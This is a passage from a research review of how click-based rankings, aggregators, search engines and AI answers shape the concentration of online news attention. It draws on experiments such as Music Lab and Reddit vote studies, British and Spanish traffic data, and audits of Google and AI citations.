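An early lead compounds only if a higher position brings an item more clicks and those extra clicks then keep it there. Researchers have tested the first effect by reordering lists and the second by giving some items a random head start.

### How much a higher position is worth

Ordinary click logs are a poor measure of position bias. On AltaVista, the first result got about 40 times as many clicks as the tenth, but search engines try to put the best pages first, and those pages would have attracted more clicks in any order.

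In a 2007 study, Bing Pan and colleagues tracked college students' eyes as they searched for information on Google. Some students saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and others saw the first ten in reverse order. The students favoured links near the top, even when the summaries there were less relevant. When the results were worse, they looked more carefully but still succeeded less often. Trust in Google probably added to the effect, so a less familiar search engine might have produced a weaker one.

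In a 2018 paper, the marketing researcher Raluca Ursu studied data from Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers clicked more on the hotels near the top, but once they had clicked, a hotel's position made no difference to whether they booked it.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) found a similar split between engagement and opinion on an imitation of Reddit, a site where users post links and vote them up or down. They showed 585 people the same posts in different orders. Lower-ranked posts got about 40% less engagement, though few participants mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Neither rank nor signs of other users' approval changed how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the posts were.

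Position therefore seems to affect which results people look at more than how they judge those results. Click counts combine the two effects. A ranking based on bookings per click or readers' ratings should have much less position bias.

Germano and colleagues estimated that moving up one place multiplies an item's chance of a click by a factor *b* of 1.22 for animal photos. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues estimated 1.09 for news. The factor multiplies at every step, so a longer list gives the top item a larger advantage over the bottom one. The animal photo list had 20 items and the news list had ten. The table applies both estimates to lists of the same length, with equally appealing items.

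| Clicks gained per rank | Top compared with bottom, 10 items | Top compared with bottom, 20 items | Top item's share of clicks, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.09 (news) | 2.2 times | 5 times | 14% |
| × 1.22 (photos) | 6 times | 44 times | 21% |

A real difference remains even on lists of equal length, probably because the photo list was awkward to scroll through.

Both estimates assume that each step down the ranking reduces clicks by the same proportion. On AltaVista, clicks fell much more steeply from the first result to the second than from the ninth to the tenth. Some of that difference reflects the quality of the pages, but if position bias follows the same pattern, assuming a constant proportion understates the advantage of first place.

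### Music Lab

The best-known test of whether early luck persists is Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the results in 2006. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download any they liked.

One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers measured each song's appeal by how often this group downloaded it. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads. All the worlds had the same songs and, on average, similar visitors, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference came from chance and from later visitors following earlier ones.

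A song's rank sometimes varied widely between worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the group that saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran two versions of their experiment. One showed the songs in a grid whose order was unrelated to downloads, and the other listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, and unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed from one world to another. Showing the download counts raised both measures in both versions, but more in the ordered column.

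The grid shows that people follow popularity even when it doesn't affect position. The ordered column added position bias, but it also changed the page layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The column resembles a "most read" box that prints the number of readers beside each headline. Search results usually have the order without the counts.

### Turning the chart upside down

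In a further experiment in 2008, with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let people download songs for a while and then inverted the chart in some of the worlds. The most popular song received the download count of the least popular one, the second most popular received the count of the second least popular, and so on. New visitors then saw the false counts and chose songs for themselves.

For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the chart as a whole did not stay inverted. People downloaded fewer songs overall. A site that lets bad items keep an early lead may therefore lose some traffic, which gives its operator a reason to fix the problem.

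The inversion gave the worst songs the largest possible head start, which would rarely happen by chance. The best songs still recovered, which is fairly strong evidence that a large enough difference in quality can overcome a lead. But the recovery took time, and a news story has much less time to recover than a song does.

### One extra vote

On a real website, a head start as small as one vote can raise a comment's final score. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on 101,281 comments on a social news site, some of which got one extra vote at random. A positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. When the extra vote was negative, other users corrected it. The site listed comments by time instead of popularity, so the positive effect came from people seeing the score, not from the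 comment's position.

On Reddit, votes affect a post's position. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) wrote a program that picked a new post every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. It randomly upvoted the post, downvoted it or left it alone, then checked the score four days later. They removed their own vote from the scores before comparing 93,019 posts.

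Glenski and Weninger found that one upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvote also made a post 8% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 25% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases in small probabilities, since at least half of all posts ended with two points or fewer. A few posts with very high scores dominate the averages, but the difference was still clear when the top 1% of scores were left out.

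One would expect the larger effect at the top if early votes lead to more votes. Glenski and Weninger attribute it mainly to visibility, because a higher score moves a post to where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are positive. They didn't measure visibility directly, and Muchnik's result suggests the score itself may have played a part.

The results differed for comments, where a random upvote did not clearly raise the average score but a downvote lowered it by 37%. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote can be enough to hide a comment in a busy discussion. A downvote on a post, however, did not reduce its chance of reaching a very high score.

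A larger head start may help little more than a small one. In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested this on four websites by giving money to random projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, favourable ratings to reviewers on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. Early success led to more success in all four cases, but bigger gifts added little advantage. If early leads always compounded, a bigger gift should have produced a much bigger gap. The result looks more like the case in Germano and Sobbrio's model where α is below 1 and early leads fade.

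Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg studied material closer to news, asking people to read and rate social media posts shown in various orders. According to Glenski and Weninger, ordering by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences changed the final scores. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers many uninteresting posts.

### When a worse story can stay on top

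The experiments don't show how long a wrong order can last. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, proved when it can last forever. Their theorem covers lists in which the chances of a click depend only on the current order, not on how far ahead the leader is.

They first show that the order must eventually stop changing. This requires that whenever the item ahead is at least as good as the one behind, it gains clicks faster on average. Ordinary position bias meets this condition.

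They then show that the orders that can be final are those in which every item, in its current position, gets more clicks on average than the item just below it. If the upper item of a pair gains faster, the gap tends to widen and has some chance of never closing. If the two gain at the same rate, the gap wanders up and down until it reaches zero. If the lower item gains faster, it eventually overtakes the upper one.

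For a two-item example, suppose 90% of readers look at the upper of two headlines and 60% look at the lower one. Readers who look at story A click it 40% of the time, and readers who look at story B click it 50% of the time. The expected clicks per 100 readers are:

| Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| A on top | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| B on top | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |

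B is the better story, but either order can become permanent because whichever story is on top gets more clicks. As in the earlier two-story example, a story gets 1.5 times as many clicks in the upper position as in the lower one, so B would be certain to overtake A only if it were at least 1.5 times as attractive.

The example also shows how much the final ranking depends on the first few clicks. If the stories start level, a coin toss settles ties, and each reader decides about the two stories independently, the worse story has about a 22% chance of ending up permanently on top. If the worse story starts ten clicks ahead, its chance rises to about 95%.

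Longer lists have many more possible final orders. If ten stories are equally attractive, any of their 3.6 million orders can last. If they differ, a story can hold its position only if the one just below it is less than *b* times as attractive. With *b* at 1.09, a story that is 10% more attractive than the one above it will eventually overtake it. But ten stories could stay in exactly the wrong order if each were just under 9% more attractive than the one above, even though the last would be more than twice as attractive as the first.

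Correcting clicks for position doesn't always stop an early lead from compounding. Analytis and colleagues point out that an item's popularity can make it more useful or seem more useful, as with a social networking app. People would then have a reason to choose the leader wherever it is ranked. This applies less to news, although some people want to read what everyone else is talking about.

The effect of favouring popular items also depends on how thoroughly people explore a list. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market in which looking further takes effort. Favouring popular items helped the best ones reach the top only within a narrow middle range of effort. Outside that range, it was more likely to hold good items back.

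A "most read" box of ten articles adds a sharp cut-off, because readers don't see the eleventh. In *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems*, Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2021) designed a simulation in which the tenth and eleventh articles start one click apart. They propose choosing the articles by lottery instead, with chances proportional to clicks raised to a power γ (gamma, unrelated to the earlier measure of like-minded preference). With γ at 1, an article with 100 clicks is only 1% more likely to be picked in a given draw than one with 99. A very large γ produces the usual most-read list, while a negative γ favours articles with few clicks.

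### News outlets on Reddit

None of these experiments followed news outlets over time. Hagar and Shaw (2022) did in *Concentration without cumulative advantage*, using 630,248 posts from Reddit's three largest news forums, r/news, r/worldnews and r/politics. The posts date from January to September 2018, and each links to a story on another website. The fullest account of the work is in Hagar's dissertation, *Computational Study of News Systems* (2023).

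For each day, the researchers ranked outlets by their average score per post. An outlet here means a web domain, so YouTube and Twitter count as outlets. Every post starts with one point, and the researchers left out domains that averaged no more than that.

Attention was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.92 in r/news, 0.93 in r/worldnews and 0.78 in r/politics. But the outlet in first place changed almost every day. An outlet that appeared in a forum one day had only about an even chance of appearing there the next. Two-thirds of outlets appeared on five days or fewer, and only 46 appeared on all 273 days.

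Hagar and Shaw then compared two simple explanations. In the first, an outlet's lead compounds:

**next day's score = today's score × (1 + growth rate) + 1**

The growth rates came from the real data. In the second, each day is a fresh lottery:

**next day's score = a random draw from all outlets' daily scores + 1**

In both cases, an outlet's score was zero on days when nobody posted its stories. The researchers ran each simulation for 273 days and compared how often outlets moved from one rank to another.

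| | r/news | r/politics | r/worldnews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini in the real data | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Gini if leads compound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gini if each day is a lottery | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

In the model where leads compounded, a few outlets took everything and kept it. The lottery model was 1.6 to 3 times closer to the real movements between ranks, depending on the forum, by the researchers' measure of distance.

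The match in Gini coefficients is weaker evidence because the lottery drew its scores from the real data, so it was bound to produce some inequality. The compounding model was also extreme, since a score that grows by 5% a day becomes about 600,000 times as large in 273 days. Hagar and Shaw didn't test a modest advantage that raises an outlet's chances without letting it dominate, which could fit the data better than either model.

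They also trained a program to predict which outlets would do well each day, using 17 inputs, including the outlet's web traffic, its recent scores and the wording of the posts. Its best result was for r/politics, where it separated the top half from the bottom half with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance at picking out the top 10% or the top 1%.

The outlet's average score over the previous week was the most useful information, which suggests at least a little continuity in the daily order. An outlet's web traffic and the number of links to it helped very little.

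Ranking outlets by average score per post makes the rankings look less stable than total attention may have been, because a small outlet can easily come first for a day. Suppose an outlet has 20 posts, one with 40,000 points and the others with ten each. Its average is about 2,000, so an outlet with a single post that gets 5,000 points ranks above it.

Large differences between outlets seem to have lasted. Over nine months in r/politics, the leading outlet collected 20.6 million points, while the median outlet collected 408. How well each post does may depend largely on luck, but an outlet whose stories people post every day gets far more chances to do well.

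### Why a snapshot can't reveal the cause

Suppose ten outlets share 100 visits a day. Each morning a lottery picks one outlet to get 91 visits, and the others get one each. The Gini coefficient is 0.81 every day. Over 1,000 days, however, each outlet wins about 100 times, so their totals are roughly equal. If the same outlet won every day, the Gini coefficient would be 0.81 both for each day and for the whole period.

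Tracking outlets over time can rule out the possibility that the leader changes at random, but an outlet that stays ahead may simply be better or more famous than its rivals. Researchers can distinguish that explanation from a compounding lead only when some outlets get a head start at random.

| Cause of the inequality | Is one day's traffic unequal? | Does the same outlet keep leading? | What happens after a random head start? |
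|---|---|---|---|
| Daily luck | Yes | No | The advantage disappears |
| Lasting quality or fame | Yes | Yes | The advantage fades |
| A lead that compounds | Yes | Yes | The advantage lasts or grows |

*How individual behaviors drive inequality in online community sizes* (2020) criticises earlier work for attributing the unequal sizes of online groups to cumulative advantage without connecting that advantage to what individuals do.

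Sudden changes in popularity can also count against a pure rich-get-richer account. In *Popularity contest*, Thomas summarises work by Jacob Ratkiewicz and colleagues on Wikipedia pages and Chilean websites, which both had bursts of popularity that models based only on existing popularity failed to reproduce. Outside events, such as an actress winning a major award, can send people to a page that few had visited before. Ratkiewicz and colleagues matched the data better by letting pages in their model jump at random to a higher rank.

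### What happens when old posts drop away

Reddit lowers posts as they age, which makes a lead much harder to keep. In the ranking code that Reddit once made public, a post needed ten times the score to stay level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. A post with 10,000 points would rank level with a 1,000-point post submitted 12.5 hours later, or a 100-point post submitted 25 hours later. If Reddit's 2018 ranking worked roughly the same way, even an enormous lead would have lasted only a day or two.

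Voting follows the same timetable. Hagar tracked 1,160 posts in r/news that reached at least 100 points, and nearly all their votes came within 24 hours, however popular they became. *From User Comments to On-line Conversations* (2012) reports that on Digg, another site where users voted on links, attention to a story similarly levelled off at about the time newer stories replaced it on the page.

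The random-vote experiment and the outlet rankings are compatible because Reddit scores each post separately. An early vote can help a post for as long as people see it, but the outlet's next post starts again with one point. An outlet can carry over an advantage only if users remember it, submit more of its stories or vote for them because of its name.

In Germano and Sobbrio's model, by contrast, each website has a score that carries over from one reader to the next. A news aggregator that favoured outlets with many past clicks would work more like this model. Google's Navboost records clicks for individual search results, so a new story starts with none of its own. Hagar and Shaw's findings are good evidence that a ranking can concentrate attention each day without keeping the same outlets on top, at least when every story starts from the same score, but they are much weaker evidence about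 rankings that give a new story credit for its outlet's past clicks.

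## Whether search, aggregators and AI answers concentrate news traffic

Most people get news by going straight to a news site or following links from search engines, aggregators and social media. Researchers in Britain found that visits through ranked lists were less concentrated on a few outlets than direct visits were. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ranked lists concentrated attention.

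### How British readers reached the news

In 2017 more than 6,000 British people let the polling company YouGov track their browsing on desktop and laptop computers. *Mapping Online News Discovery for Computer Users in the UK*, from Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, uses four weeks of that data, from 13 March to 10 April. It covers visits to 19 popular news outlets and two smaller, strongly partisan ones, Breitbart and the Canary. In those four weeks, 3,455 people opened 179,539 stories from these outlets. The BBC, the *Guardian* and Mail Online together accounted for 63% of those stories.

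People reached 46% of the stories from the outlet's home page or another page on its site. They reached 17% through social media, 17% through search engines and 1% through Google News. They reached the rest through other sources, such as emails and links on Wikipedia.

Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals*, found that direct traffic was highly concentrated, and that traffic from search engines, social media and aggregators was much less so. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of traffic. The index is 1 if a single outlet gets all the traffic, and about 0.05 if 21 outlets get equal traffic.

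The BBC accounts for much of the difference. According to the Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news*, the BBC published almost half of the stories people reached directly, but only about 15–20% of those they reached through other platforms. The HHI squares each outlet's share, so one dominant outlet raises it a lot. The last column of the table shows the lowest HHI possible for each route given the BBC's share, which would occur if the other 20 outlets divided the rest equally.

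| How people reached the story | BBC's share | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Almost half | About 0.25 |
| Search, social media or aggregators | 15–20% | 0.06–0.07 |

The real figures were higher, since the other outlets were far from equal. The comparison also depends on Britain having an unusually dominant public broadcaster. In a country without one, direct traffic might be less concentrated, so search would have less concentration to reduce.

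The outlets that did better on other platforms were mostly large too. The *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Mail Online each got more visits from search engines than the BBC did, and the *Guardian* and the *Independent* led on social media. The researchers didn't track local newspapers, so their figures can't show whether search helps or hurts those papers.

In *Ipsos Iris passive monitoring data analysis* (2022), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, repeated the analysis with phones and tablets included. It covered the same 21 outlets and used records from more than 13,000 people between 15 September and 15 October 2021. Direct traffic was again the most concentrated. Traffic from search engines was generally the least concentrated, followed by traffic from Facebook.

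Ofcom couldn't see which links people clicked, so it inferred how they reached each article from the order of their visits. In its main analysis, it counted a visit to an article as direct if the person had opened the outlet's home page within the previous five steps. By that rule, 48% of visits were direct and 17% came from Google Search. Under other plausible rules, the direct share ranged from 43% to 67%, but direct traffic was always the most concentrated.

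The data also left out articles read in news apps. People spent more than twice as much time in the BBC News app as in Mail Online's, the most used newspaper app, so including apps would probably not have made direct reading look much more evenly spread.

### Where direct habits come from

Search rankings may account for some of the concentration in direct traffic, because readers who visit a site directly may have first found it through search. Someone who discovered the *Guardian* through Google in 2010 and bookmarked it would count as a direct visitor in 2017. Rankings probably don't explain much of the BBC's lead, since it was famous long before search engines.

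Search traffic also reflects habit. After a terrorist attack near the UK Parliament on 22 March 2017, some people in the YouGov panel searched for "BBC" along with words about the attack, so they had chosen the outlet before they saw any results. Without such searches, search traffic might have looked even less concentrated.

People who found news through search more than 20 times in the month visited an average of 9.8 outlets, compared with 4.5 for everyone. This gap exaggerates the effect of searching, because anyone who reads a lot of news has more chances to visit many outlets. People who search a lot may also have wider interests.

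Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen compared each person's reading from one week to the next, so lasting differences between people, such as age or education, can't explain their results. People's reading was more evenly spread across outlets in weeks when they used search engines, social media or aggregators more than usual, and less evenly spread in weeks when they went directly to news sites more than usual.

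A big news event could still lead to both more direct visits and less varied reading in the same week, without one causing the other. The attack near Parliament happened during the tracking period, and 76% of the people who read about it that day used the BBC's website. More than half used nothing else. Direct visits made up 72% of all visits to stories about the attack, far above the usual level.

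Ofcom's *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025) grouped by topic the headlines that about 8,500 people had opened in autumn 2021. People who relied more on search engines, social media and aggregators used more outlets but read about a narrower range of topics. That could happen if someone searches for one story and opens five accounts of it. The finding is a correlation, like the traffic comparisons.

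### When Google News closed in Spain

A better test is to take an aggregator away and see what people read instead. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, after a new copyright law required aggregators to pay newspapers for showing extracts and did not let newspapers waive the payment. Yahoo and Bing then closed their news aggregators there too.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the closure using the browsing records of Spanish users of Microsoft products. They matched 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who hadn't, pairing people who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure. Neither person in a pair had Google News by then, so similar reading presumably meant similar tastes. Any difference between them before the closure should then be due to Google News.

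Before Google News closed, its users did 24% of their news reading through it. After the closure, their total news reading, including views of Google News's own pages, fell by about a fifth. The next table excludes those pages and gives the paper's estimates as percentage changes caused by the closure, converted from differences in logarithms.

| Publishers | All pages | Articles | Home and section pages |
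|---|---|---|---|
| All | −9% | −25% | +9% |
| The 20 largest | −2% | −18% | +15% |
| Smaller ones | −23% | −36% | −4% |

The changes of 2% and 4% are not statistically significant. The largest publishers lost article views but gained home page visits, because readers went back to browsing those pages for stories. Smaller publishers lost article views without an offsetting gain. Together, the figures imply that the 20 largest publishers' share of these people's reading rose from about 67% to 72%.

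Publishers earn much of their advertising income from their home pages, which may help explain why mainly the bigger newspapers had pushed for the law. Google News competed with the bigger newspapers' home pages, but it helped small publishers reach people who might not have heard of them or thought their home pages worth a visit.

Readers didn't replace all the news they had lost. They read less breaking news, less serious news and less about subjects that their favourite outlets covered poorly. An aggregator has an advantage with all of these because it can link to whichever outlet publishes a story first, or to the only one that covers it.

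Calzada and Gil (2016) studied the same closure by comparing traffic to Spanish outlets with traffic in countries where Google News stayed open. In the published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, they report that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8–14%. Athey and colleagues see this as support for their estimate, but theirs covers only Google News users, while Calzada and Gil's covers everyone who visited the outlets. If only Google News users changed their habits, total visits should have fallen by a smaller percentage than those users' visits did. The closure of other aggregators may account for some of the gap. Both teams agree that aggregators bring publishers more visits than they take away.

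An earlier study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker looked at a dispute in which Google News dropped stories from the Associated Press, a news agency, for about seven weeks. During that time, fewer people went on from Google News to other news sites.

The Spanish evidence is strong for Google News but applies less clearly to search engines. Athey and colleagues also calculated an HHI for each reader on each topic before the closure. The average over 15 topics was 0.69 for stories reached through Google News, 0.84 for stories found by searching and 0.85 for direct visits. On a given topic, searchers stuck to one outlet about as much as people who went directly to a news site.

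That fits the British finding that search spreads traffic overall. If ten people search for a story and each reads a single, different outlet, every reader has an HHI of 1, while the market as a whole has an HHI of 0.1. The individual figures should also be read with some caution, because anyone who reads only one article on a topic automatically gets a 1. This makes a route look more concentrated if people use it for only an article or two.

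The Spanish study can't show whether Google News had given small outlets readers who stayed with them, because its method assumes that the aggregator had no lasting effect on what people read. It also doesn't show whether the small outlets produced their own reporting or mostly rewrote stories from larger ones.

Google News reopened in Spain in June 2022, after a change in the law let publishers negotiate with it individually. The reopening could allow a cleaner test than the removal did. Athey and colleagues note that their analysis would have been simpler if Google News had been introduced rather than removed, because they could then have matched readers before any of them had used it.

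### What Google puts at the top

Traffic data record which sites readers visited. To find out what a search engine offers readers, researchers conduct audits, in which they run searches themselves and save the results.

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, audited Google's Top Stories box, which showed three news articles side by side on many results pages. Each day from 30 October to 30 November 2017, they picked serious news stories that were trending in the United States and chose a search term for each. A program ran each search once a minute for 24 hours, from a browser with no history. The audit covered 188 different search terms and recorded 927,494 appearances of articles from 678 sources.

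CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had 23% of the appearances. The top 20 sources had 52%, and none of them was a local outlet. The other 658 sources averaged less than 0.1% each.

Much of this concentration came from some sources appearing for many more search terms than others. CNN appeared for 106 of the 188 search terms, while 313 sources appeared for only one. Varied searches therefore spread attention less here than Fortunato and colleagues' model would predict.

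Some individual searches were also very concentrated. Google showed 38 sources over a day of searches for Rex Tillerson, then the US secretary of state, but *The New York Times* and CNN took 75% of the appearances. By contrast, three sources split the appearances evenly in a few searches about small towns. Trielli and Diakopoulos also ranked all sources by how often they appeared on the topics where they appeared at all. Local outlets, which appeared often but on few topics, ranked highest.

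The audit measured the top outlets' share of appearances, not their share of readers. It gave every search term equal weight, though people searched for some far more than others. Trielli and Diakopoulos had traffic data from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to publishers' sites, for about 42% of the articles. For the typical search term, an article received about 68 visits from Google for each minute that the program recorded it in the box. For searches about Matt Lauer, a television presenter facing complaints of sexual harassment, the figure was nearly 4,000.

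An hour in the box was associated with 10.7% more visits from Google. The figure was highest for the middle position, at 15.5%, compared with about 9% for the left and 7% for the right. These are correlations, and an important story would both attract more clicks and be more likely to appear in the box. They support the part of the feedback loop where placement brings clicks, but the audit can't show whether those clicks made an outlet more likely to appear again.

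About 84% of the appearances went to articles less than a day old. That limits any one article's lead but favours outlets with enough staff to keep publishing updates, so the same large newsrooms can return to the top each day with new articles.

Local outlets also fared poorly in a larger audit, published in 2020 by Sean Fischer, Kokil Jaidka and Yphtach Lelkes. The researchers ran searches for every county in the United States and analyzed about 12 million Google News results. National outlets dominated unless the search was about something of local interest. Local outlets were no more likely to appear in results for counties that had more of them.

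A ranking that learned from clicks across the whole country could produce this pattern, because a national outlet can collect clicks everywhere. A ranking that gave extra weight to well-known or heavily linked sites could also produce it. Auditors see only the results, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The audits and the traffic studies conflict less than they seem to. Search can take visits away from the BBC and still send most of them to other national outlets. Spain's "smaller" publishers included everyone outside the top 20, many of them probably well known. Search engines and aggregators spread attention more widely than readers' own habits do, but there is little sign that they spread it as far as local news.

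### Which outlets AI systems cite

A page of search results can show ten or more links. An AI system usually answers the question itself and cites a few sources, so it could easily narrow the range of sources again.

In early 2026, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 made-up questions about UK news to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They found that the four systems drew on a narrow range of prominent news brands. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used the shares of each system's ten most-cited brands to calculate its HHI, a measure of concentration. He compared the results with his and Fletcher's 2017 figures for direct visits and other routes, and concluded that the AI systems looked much more concentrated.

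This is a useful warning, but he compared different things. The 2017 figures count stories that people opened, while the AI figures count references that few people may have clicked. The questions put to the AI were also invented, and real users might ask about a wider range of subjects.

Measuring each system separately can also make the market look more concentrated than it is. Suppose there are 11 outlets and two equally popular AI systems. One system gives half of its citations to outlet A and 5% to each of the others, and the second does the same with outlet B. Each system has an HHI of about 0.28, but their combined citations have an HHI of about 0.17. The 2017 search figures already combined several search engines, although Google would have dominated them.

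In 2025, the researcher Kai-Cheng Yang analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google AI systems. Only 9% were to news sources. Each company's systems cited different outlets, but in every case a small number of outlets received a large share of the news citations. The data came from a website where people compared answers from two systems side by side, so real users asked the questions, though they were probably keener on AI than most people.

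Neither study explains why these outlets were cited more often than others. An AI system may cite an outlet often because a search engine ranks it highly, because its owner has a licensing deal with the AI company, or because competing outlets block the programs that collect web pages. Only the first reason would involve a ranking that learns from clicks.

There is some evidence that past clicks can influence which web pages Google's Gemini models cite. According to Judge Mehta's September 2025 opinion in the Google antitrust case, Google uses a system called FastSearch to find web pages for Gemini. FastSearch uses signals from RankEmbed, a model trained partly on search logs, which include clicks. The opinion doesn't show how strong this influence is. It is not publicly known whether clicks affect which sources ChatGPT and Perplexity cite.

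### Fewer clicks from search

AI answers can also change news traffic by giving people less reason to visit a website. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults. When the results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

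The summary may not have caused the whole difference. Google was more likely to show one for long searches and questions, some of which have short answers that don't require a click. A proper test would randomly show or hide the summary for the same searches.

Figures from publishers are less clear. *Publisher traffic sources* (Tobitt, August 2025) reported that Chartbeat's data on 565 publishers suggested search's share of their traffic had been stable over the previous year. But the data counted Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, as search, and Discover had overtaken ordinary search as the main source of traffic from Google. Growth in Discover could therefore have hidden a fall in ordinary search traffic.

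Later data showed that search traffic to news sites dropped by a third in one year, according to Reuters Institute figures in the Irish Examiner's *Publishers fear chatbots and AI search summaries mean another drop in traffic*. The figures came from Chartbeat's records for more than 2,500 sites, and the drop was larger in the United States, as Ammon News' *Publishers fear AI search summaries and chatbots mean 'end of traffic era'* reported. Lifestyle, celebrity and travel stories were affected much more than current affairs and live reporting. AI summaries appeared on only about a tenth of American results pages at the time, so they may not account for the whole drop.

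Chatbots have sent back very little of this traffic. According to figures Nielsen quotes for one group of publishers, ChatGPT sent them 4.6 million visits, Perplexity sent about 450,000, and Google sent more than a thousand times as many as ChatGPT. Even if chatbots cite only a few outlets, their links have hardly affected how visits are distributed. Chatbots could have a much larger effect on what people read in the answers themselves, which visit counts don't measure.

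A loss of search traffic could concentrate visits even if search results stayed the same. Suppose a large outlet gets 1,000 visits a day, a tenth of them from search, and a smaller one gets 300, half of them from search. If search traffic falls by a third, the large outlet loses 3% of its visits and the smaller one loses 17%. The large outlet then gets 3.9 times as many visits as the smaller one, up from 3.3 times.

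British outlets differ widely in how much they rely on direct visits. In 2017, 78% of visits to BBC stories were direct, compared with 14% for the *Sun* and 13% for the *Independent*. Ofcom's 2021 data also showed that the BBC relied mainly on direct visits, while the *Express* and the *Independent* depended far more on search engines and social media. A smaller outlet with loyal direct readers would be safer, but few small outlets probably have them, because small brands tend to have less loyal customers, a pattern known as double jeopardy.

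### What fewer clicks do to the ranking

A ranking that learns from clicks gets less data when people stop clicking. If every result loses the same proportion of its clicks, each result's share of clicks stays the same, and so does α, the strength of position bias. In Germano and Sobbrio's model, a lead that would have compounded still compounds, but more slowly.

Chance also matters more when AI summaries reduce the number of real clicks. Suppose two pages get equal exposure, and each click has a 55% chance of going to the better one. At Pew's two click rates, 1,000 searches would produce 150 clicks without an AI summary and 80 with one. The better page would then be ahead about 89% of the time without the summary and 82% with it. After only 100 searches, the figures would be about 65% and 61%.

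Losing clicks hardly matters for a common search that Google has recorded for 13 months, but it matters more for a breaking story, where the ranking has hours to learn which articles readers prefer. With fewer clicks, Google would presumably have to rely more on other signals, such as links and the source's reputation, which are likely to favour established outlets.

More of the remaining clicks may also come from people who want a particular outlet's account, such as the BBC's, because people who want a quick fact can stop at the summary. If that happens often, click counts will increasingly reflect loyalty to familiar outlets, and a ranking that learns from them will move those outlets up for everyone else. Nobody has yet measured this, but Google could check by comparing clicks on pages with and without a summary.

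Readers do even less to correct the citations in AI answers. If people click a source link in only one summary in a hundred, a poor choice of source will rarely show up in the click data. Ratings of the answers may not help much either, since Yang found that the quality of the news sources an AI system cited had no significant effect on which answer people preferred.

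## Whether search engines or readers produce partisan news diets

During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same mix of news outlets. The two groups clicked on somewhat different outlets, and what they read elsewhere online differed more. This suggests that readers' choices matter more than Google's ranking. But earlier clicks may have influenced the results people saw, and comparing results with clicks over the same few months can't show whether they did.

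### What Google showed people and what they clicked

Researchers can't tell from a log of clicks whether someone picked Fox News out of ten varied results or was offered only conservative outlets, so they also need to know which results were on the page.

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans about their politics and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension recorded the first page of results from each Google search, the results people followed, and their browsing history.

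| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Google results pages | 105,327 from 276 people | 227,659 from 459 people |
| Results people followed | 279,680 from 262 people | 212,796 from 459 people |
| All web pages visited | 14.7 million from 333 people | 31.2 million from 688 people |

*Nature* published the study in 2023 with slightly smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023).

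The researchers scored each outlet's partisanship using the Twitter accounts of registered voters. Scores run from −1, for an outlet shared only by Democrats, to 1, for an outlet shared only by Republicans. *The New York Times* scored −0.26, Fox News 0.61 and Breitbart 0.74. The researchers then averaged the scores of the news outlets on each results page, giving more weight to those near the top. With three outlets on a page, the top one gets 61% of the weight.

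They also classed 2,962 sites as unreliable, using an earlier academic list of fake news sites and ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. The "partisan gap" in the table is the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

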